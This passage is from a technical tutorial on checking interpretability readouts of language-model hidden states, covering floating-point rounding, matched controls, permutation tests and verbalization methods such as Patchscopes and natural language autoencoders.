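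In the paper's example, the probability of the answer "18" falls from 0.90 to 0.05, a patch effect of 17. If it fell to 0.005 instead, the effect would be 179, and at 0.0005 it would be 1,799, though the drop in probability is almost the same in each case (0.85, 0.895 and 0.8995). The score is therefore least stable for the most effective patches. More baseline prompts would not help, because the small denominator is the probability measured after the patch.

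The paper's log scale keeps a few huge values from hiding the rest. When a patch raises the answer's probability, the effect is negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Adding 1 to the effect before taking the logarithm gives log(p before / p after), which is defined whether the patch raises or lowers the probability.

A large patch effect shows that the model moved away from its original answer, which may have been right or wrong. The experimenters therefore also counted how often a patch led to the correct answer. They computed the share of successful patches for each maths problem, then averaged these shares over the problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 41.8% for patches from verbs and 13.2% for patches from the numbers that go into a calculation.

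This mean of ratios is sensible because it gives every problem the same weight, however long its written solution, and no problem can contribute more than 100%. A problem with only one or two eligible tokens makes the average noisier but can't dominate it the way prompt A did.

### How computers round logits

A computer stores a value such as a logit in a fixed number of bits. In floating-point formats, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the scale, and others hold a fraction, which sets the digits. More fraction bits mean a smaller gap between neighbouring values, and more exponent bits mean a wider range.

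| Format | Total bits | Fraction bits | Gap between numbers from 16 to 32 | Effect of one gap on a probability | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| float16 | 16 | 10 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 0.125 | 13% | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Many models run in bfloat16 because it takes half the memory of float32 and covers almost the same range. But a bfloat16 logit between 16 and 32 can only be 16, 16.125, 16.25 and so on. Since exp(0.125) is 1.13, moving up one step raises a token's probability relative to the others by 13%.

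Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Exact logits of 18.40 and 18.43 both become 18.375, so the software picks the top token by an arbitrary rule, such as vocabulary order. Exact logits of 18.43 and 18.44 become 18.375 and 18.5, which makes the second token 13% more probable than the first instead of 1%.

Rounding does not erase larger gaps between logits. In the "bank" example, the assumed layer-15 logits give a difference between " shore" and " finance" of −1.20, which becomes −1.25 after rounding to bfloat16. A log-odds shift from the baseline uses four logits. Rounding can move each logit between 16 and 32 by up to 0.0625, so the shift can be wrong by up to 0.25 nats. The researcher can still trust a shift of 2.71 nats, but not one of 0.1 nats.

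Rounding also happens inside every layer, and its effect depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 16 + 0.05 rounds back to 16, so adding 0.05 twice leaves 16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.1, and 16 + 0.1 rounds to 16.125. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many prompts the GPU processes together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) identifies this variation in order as a reason the same model and prompt can produce different text on different hardware.

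### How often rounding changes the top token

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in bfloat16 and float16. They always took the token with the highest logit, without random sampling. Depending on the model and task, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

In a test of 100 maths problems with the small model TinyLlama-1.1B, 59 led to different text depending on the number format. At the point where the texts separated, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two tokens tied exactly in bfloat16. In comparable cases where the formats agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. This gap mattered far more than the rounding error that had built up over the model's 22 layers, which was no larger in the cases that differed.

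These percentages overstate the risk for a hidden-layer readout, which uses only a single step. A long text has many steps where a near tie can occur, and one changed token can alter everything after it. The two highest logits were within 0.001 of each other at only 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. Near ties are probably more common in early layers, though, where readouts are often flat.

Different text can still give the same result. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of prompts, but in 97.6% of cases the two programs both passed their tests or both failed. In 19% of cases on maths problems, the choice of format changed whether the final answer was correct.

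Other studies kept the number format fixed and varied the hardware or the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, both accuracy and answer length varied across these combinations. In float32, the variation in the top token's probability was close to zero.

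*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model Qwen3-8B processed one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output differed from the prompt's output alone from token 58 onwards. In the three larger batches (32 identical prompts, 128 identical prompts and a mixed batch of 128), the output matched. The test shows that batch size can change a result, but not how often it does.

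### Probabilities that become exactly zero

Float16 has finer steps than bfloat16 but a much narrower range. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so any probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. The ratio p/p0 is infinite if only p0 becomes zero, and undefined if both do. Smoothing would hide the problem by returning a normal-looking score, so it is best to count the exact zeros before adding e.

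Slightly larger probabilities don't round to zero, but they lose most of their accuracy. Near the bottom of its range, float16 can store only multiples of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a baseline of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is rounded to 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the ratio comes out a third too high.

Rounding also affects probabilities near 1. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.996, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to 1. Its log-odds are then infinite instead of 6.9, because 1 − p is zero.

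The remedy is to convert the logits to float32 and compute log-probabilities from them without computing probabilities first. Most libraries call this calculation log-softmax. It subtracts the highest logit before exponentiating, as log-sum-exp does with log-probabilities.

If a token's logit is 110 below that of a dominant top token, its probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. This rounds to zero even in float32, so taking the logarithm of the softmax output would fail, while log-softmax returns −110. The researcher can also compute log-odds without computing 1 − p, by subtracting the log-sum-exp of all other tokens' logits from the token's own logit.

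### What float32 cannot restore

Computing log-softmax in float32 can't recover digits that the logits lost to rounding. If two different logits both round to 18.375 in bfloat16, their tokens remain tied after conversion to float32.

Experiments by Du and colleagues confirm this. They tried to make the bfloat16 and float16 outputs agree by sorting the finished logits into coarse bins or multiplying them all by a constant, but neither had any effect. They got better agreement by multiplying the final hidden state by the output matrix again, in float32, whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of prompts with identical text by 22 to 36 percentage points. Recomputing only the top two tokens worked as well as recomputing the whole vocabulary.

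A logit lens allows the same correction at every layer because it uses the same output matrix. The researcher can convert the saved hidden state and the matrix to float32 before multiplying them. The result still contains rounding errors from the layers that produced the hidden state. In a Patchscope, the layers after the insertion add more.

Switching only part of the model to float32 may not help. When Du and colleagues extended the float32 calculation from the output matrix back into the last layers, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. At batch sizes of 8 or more, even using float32 for the output matrix alone stopped working. If the model fits in memory, running all of it in float32 is safer. If it doesn't, float16 may be better than bfloat16, since Du and colleagues found its outputs closer to those of float32. With float16, computing the log-softmax in float32 keeps small probabilities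 from becoming zero.

The baseline and patched runs should also use the same format, hardware and batch size, so that a change in rounding isn't mistaken for an effect of the hidden state. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* follows this practice, with a batch size of 1 and deterministic software settings throughout. These settings make a run repeatable but don't remove its rounding errors. To see how large those errors are, the researcher can rerun about twenty sentences entirely in float32. If the log ratio of " shore" changes by 0.02, rounding could explain a difference of 0.02 between two layers, but not a log ratio of 3.40.

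## Testing whether a measured shift is real

Rounding can't explain a log ratio of 3.40 for " shore", but other explanations are possible. Any vector inserted at layer 15 might raise the probability of " shore", or the researcher may have looked at so many layers and words that a large shift was bound to appear by chance. She can test these explanations separately.

### Six checks

| Check | What the researcher does | What a failure shows |
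|---|---|---|
| 1. Known answer | Inserts the hidden state of "shore" itself, from "They walked along the shore" | The method can't read this kind of content, so a low score for "bank" would mean nothing |
| 2. Unrelated words | Inserts hidden states of words such as "violin", from the same layer | Any hidden state from that layer raises " shore" |
| 3. Random vectors | Inserts random vectors as long as the original hidden state | Disturbing the target prompt is enough to raise " shore" |
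| 4. Control tokens | Scores unrelated tokens with a similar baseline probability, in sets of the same size | Words this rare often rise as much |
| 5. Rewording | Changes the wording of the target prompt | The shift depends on one particular prompt |
| 6. Second measure | Computes the log-odds shift as well as the ratio | The conclusion depends on the scale |

The first check can fail badly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B named a country's currency correctly in 79% of cases when it read its own hidden states, but Ministral 8B never did when it read Llama's. Ministral's wrong answers would therefore not be evidence that Llama's hidden states lack the information.

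*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why the second check is needed. The experimenters studied fine-tuned models, each with its own target word, and had a language model describe how fine-tuning had changed the hidden states. The descriptions rarely mentioned another model's word, except for "book" and "song". For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models unrelated to books, so the high success rate on the "book" model overstated how well the method detected the target word.

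A random vector is a weaker control than a real hidden state. In GPT-2, a few components of real hidden states have extreme values that a random vector lacks, so the later layers may process the two very differently. A stricter test starts from the layer's average hidden state and adds a random vector whose length equals the original hidden state's distance from that average. If the probability of " shore" still doesn't rise, its rise with the original hidden state depended on the direction of that state's offset from the average, not just on the offset's size.

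Control tokens need to resemble the candidate in everything except meaning. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tests how well a model's output matrix separates categories of words, matches its control tokens on frequency, length in characters, the size of their row in the matrix, whether they start with a space, and token type (lower case, digits and so on). When the score is a ratio, the baseline probability matters most, because it sets the highest possible score. If the river set contains three tokens, each control set should also contain three, with a similar total baseline probability. The researcher should also remove any control token that fits the sentence, such as " boat".

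A researcher should rerun the original prompt before attributing a failure of the fifth check to the new wording. Li and colleagues got an average Patchscopes accuracy of 0.38 when they spread the runs over several GPUs and 0.49 when they ran them one after another. A change in score is evidence that the wording matters only if it is larger than the change from rerunning the same prompt.

### The cost of searching

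A test with a 5% false-positive rate keeps to that rate only if the researcher runs it once. Suppose she tests all 32 layers of a model. If the layers gave independent results, at least one would pass by chance in 81% of cases:

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real figure is lower. But if she also tries five candidate words at four positions, she has 640 scores, and on average 32 of them will pass by chance.

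In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found "active" spots because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of spots they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model. The experimenters gave the model random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it, and tested many directions in every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, even though the model had not been trained.

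The experimenters expect a standard correction to remove these correlations. A small classifier trained on the random model's hidden states also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result. Random layers still pass on some information about which words a text contains. The paper therefore recommends also comparing a trained model with a randomised copy, since an effect in the trained model can be well above chance and still no larger than in the copy.

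### A permutation test over all layers

The researcher can correct for her search by giving every control word the same opportunity to score highly:

1. Choose 200 control words matched to " shore", before looking at their scores.
2. At each layer, compute the log ratio of every word to its own layer average, using the same river sentence.
3. Keep only each word's highest score over all layers.
4. Count the controls whose highest score is at least as high as that of " shore".

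With the layer averages from the "bank" example, " shore" had ratios of 1, 10 and 3, which are log ratios of 0, 2.30 and 1.10. The scores for three of the controls might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Word | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " shore" | 0.00 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| " violin" | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| " candle" | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
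| " ticket" | 2.50 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 2.50 |

Suppose 4 of the 200 controls reach 2.30 at some layer, " ticket" among them. With b controls reaching the score out of m:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1) = 5 / 201 ≈ 0.025

If " shore" were no different from its controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so its probability of landing in the top five would be 5/201. This is a permutation test because it compares the actual result with the results we would get if we moved the label "candidate" to other words.

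Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. Using b/m instead gives 0.020 here, which is only slightly too low. But if no control reached the score, b/m would be zero, and 200 controls can't show that chance could never produce that score. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and they will remain significant after any correction, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Scanning a whole vocabulary for shifted tokens can produce false positives in the same way.

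Testing each layer separately would overstate the result. Suppose only one control reaches 2.30 at layer 15. The p-value for that layer would then be 2/201, or 0.010, which looks two and a half times as strong. But the researcher picked layer 15 because " shore" scored highest there. If her candidate had been " ticket", which scored even higher at layer 5, she would have reported layer 5.

This use of the maximum comes from brain imaging, where *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes it for scans with many thousands of points. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that it works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest score passes the threshold. The test also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, because each control keeps its whole curve across layers.

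The Bonferroni correction can require many controls because it divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses it for groups of 12 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0042. For 32 layers, the threshold would be 0.0016, but the smallest p-value that 200 controls can produce is 1/201, or about 0.005. The researcher would need at least 639 controls for any layer to pass. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 random reassignments for each category, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for even two tests, which would set the threshold at 0.025.

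*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the layers that pass. This is more useful for mapping which layers show an effect than for claiming that any effect exists.

Using the maximum score across layers can hide a real shift at one layer if scores vary much more at another, because the more variable layer will supply most of the controls' highest scores. Dividing each score by the spread of the scores at its layer reduces the problem. If the researcher also searched over several tokens or positions, they need to run the same search on the controls.

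A p-value of 0.025 also applies only to this one sentence, and it doesn't show that the river meaning caused the shift. The word "bank" might raise " shore" in any sentence. To test whether the meaning matters, she can collect ten river sentences and ten money sentences, compute the difference between the two groups' average scores at each layer, and keep the largest difference. Then she shuffles the labels "river" and "money" 999 times and repeats the calculation each time. If the meaning makes no difference, the result from the true labels should be similar to those from the shuffled labels. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) runs a similar label shuffle and a test with random vectors, 100 times each.

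### With and without the inserted hidden state

The relevancy score in *SelfIE* is a check of this kind for whole sentences. It is a word's probability with the hidden state inserted minus its probability without it. The paper calls this a treatment effect, the usual term for the difference an intervention makes.

With invented probabilities, the scores for parts of "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" could be:

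| Word | Inserted | Not inserted | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mount" | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.399 |
| "Everest" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "popular" | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A low score, like the one for "popular", doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the information. If "Everest" had a probability of 0.94 without the insertion, it would score only 0.01, even if the hidden state specifically encoded Everest.

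A high score shows that inserting this vector shifted the probabilities compared with leaving the placeholder alone, but another vector might have done the same. To check this, the researcher can repeat the calculation using hidden states of unrelated words as the baseline instead of the untouched placeholder. The score also measures only the effect on the second prompt, so it can't show that the model used the information when it read the original sentence.

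### What the text alone would give

Both of SelfIE's runs leave out the source sentence, as does the unpatched baseline in the "bank" example. Li and colleagues asked whether methods that describe hidden states in words reveal anything beyond the source text. They call information privileged if someone can get it by looking inside the model but not by prompting it.

They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the trained method from the currency example, on six sets of questions that earlier papers had used. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency, the sport an athlete plays or the company behind a product. For comparison, they gave the same model the source text and the question in plain words, without any hidden states. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The average accuracies were:

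| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, neither method beat the text-only baseline, although LIT did better on some sets, such as athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76). Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the source text from the hidden states. Given the hidden states of all tokens, it recovered the text almost word for word. When Llama answered from these reconstructions, it did about as well as LIT or better on four of the six sets.

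The text-only baseline is hard to beat because the model computes the same hidden states while producing an answer. When a method ties with this baseline, the questions can't be used to tell whether it reads the model's knowledge or recovers the text and answers from general knowledge. These results therefore don't show that the methods ignore the hidden states.

To test whether answers came from the hidden states or from guessing, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and trained a target model on made-up biographies and interviews. They then used a copy without this training to read the target's hidden states. In the first version, the facts suited the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. LIT named the right country in 72% of cases, but this fell to 3% after the experimenters shuffled the facts among the people. In a third version, with invented names,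 countries and foods, neither LIT nor Patchscopes got a single answer right, although the target model had learned most of the facts. LIT's success in the first version probably came from guessing the country from the name.

Patchscopes still did fairly well on two of the shuffled facts, with success rates of 24% for favourite sport and 27% for favourite board game. Li and colleagues suspect these results were due to chance, because they inserted each hidden state at every layer of the reading model in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs was correct. With 32 layers and an independent 1% chance of naming the right game at each one, the success rate would be 28%.

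They also reversed the situation, so that the reading model had information about the invented people and the target did not. Accuracy should have been close to zero, but it ranged from 12% to 50%. Guessing explains some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But LIT gives only one answer, so guessing is a weaker explanation for its higher scores, such as 45% for favourite food. Those scores suggest that the name prompted the reading model to answer from its own information.

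When a shift is measured against an unpatched prompt, the source text could explain it, because the unpatched run contains neither the hidden state nor the source sentence. By layer 15, attention may have copied the word "river" into the hidden state of "bank", and the later layers of the Patchscope may then turn "river" into " shore". In that case, the ratio of 30 would be a real shift that shows only that "river" was in the sentence.

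A better comparison keeps the word but changes its meaning, as in "She crossed the river to pay a cheque into the bank". If the probability of " shore" rises as much in this sentence, the readout reflects the neighbouring words. If it rises much less, the readout depends on how the model combined the words. The word "bank" should come after "river" in both sentences, because most language models can't use words that come later.

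### Reducing invented content

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) present AVPO, a method in which one model reconstructs the source text from a single hidden state without seeing a question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. Anyone can inspect the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from a bad reconstruction or from the second model.

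After ordinary training on reconstruction, AVPO generates eight attempts for each text and trains the model to prefer those that better preserve the main idea, details, names and numbers. It was tested on 1,560 short texts from six kinds of source. For hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored up to 0.625 on questions about the main idea and 0.624 on details, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the best earlier method. On clinical summaries, which were not part of its training, it invented patients' names far less often than the methods trained directly on questions.

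The main scores may be somewhat too high, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, judged the attempts during training and also answered and graded the test questions. The reconstructions also became repetitive. When Llama read its own hidden states, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% before the preference training to 28.4% after four rounds. AVPO aims to recover the source text, so it reduces invented content but doesn't answer Li and colleagues' main objection. It gives a more accurate account of what the model read, which the researcher usually knows already.

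In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a hidden state in words and a second model rebuilds the hidden state from the description. Both train to make the rebuilt vector match the original, but a good match doesn't guarantee that each claim in the description is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the correct description always matched its hidden state better than descriptions of other hidden states did. But it matched better than a copy with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time. Changing one token rotated the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, while the vector was already 22 degrees away from the original, so a false detail barely affected the match.

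*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found wording that served as a private code between the two models and no longer helped when an independent model did the rebuilding. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) introduced extensions that reduced the number of false claims and let the describing model use several layers and positions. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

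Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four trained readers identify a secret word that another model had learned but never wrote. They compared five ways of estimating a reader's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each method and reader. When they could list the possible words in advance, scoring every candidate directly gave the highest accuracy for all four readers and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This supports using fixed candidates rather than free descriptions in the "bank" example, as the researcher already does when she tracks " shore" and " finance".

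### Readable information and used information

A shift that passes every check shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. A Patchscope changes a hidden state in a different prompt, so it can't show what the model did with "bank" in the original sentence. To find out, the researcher has to change the hidden state during the original run and see whether the model's answer changes.

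In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Every token has a direction in the Jacobian lens, and they measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". They then exchanged the two amounts:

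c = V⁺h, new h = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V contains the two directions, and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, turns the hidden state h into the two amounts, c. The swap leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged. After this swap at every position in the prompt, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

They repeated the test on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, and the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then the number of legs. This counts against the possible objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

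Another of their experiments shows that a model doesn't always use a word that can be read from its hidden layers. They gave the model passages in Spanish and set four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in the hidden layers in all four. Replacing it there with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or something associated with it, such as a famous author who wrote in it. The replacement made almost no difference when the model had to continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. A measured shift would have looked about the same in all four tasks, although the model used "Spanish" in only two of them.

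*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the reverse case, in which vectors change a model's behaviour although the logit lens can't decode them. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, because other parts of the model may hold the same information and make up for the change.

The researcher could test whether the model uses the river meaning by ending her sentence with a question about what people do at this bank. If swapping " shore" for " finance" in the hidden states changes the answer from fishing to opening an account, the model was using the river meaning. She should also swap two unrelated words, changing the hidden states by the same amount, to check that the answer doesn't change just because the hidden states were disturbed.

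### What to report

Others can recompute the score and repeat the checks if the report states:

- the exact model version, number format, hardware, batch size and order of runs
- the source sentences, the token positions and every layer examined, including those without a result
- the lens, or the full target prompt with the place and layer of the insertion
- the candidate tokens, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing any readouts
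- the method for obtaining the baseline, with the number of prompts behind it
- the formula for the score, including the base of the logarithm, any smoothing constant and the order of summing, averaging and dividing
- the control words and vectors, how the researcher matched them, and how many reached the observed score
- the log-probability of every candidate and control token, in the readouts and in the baseline
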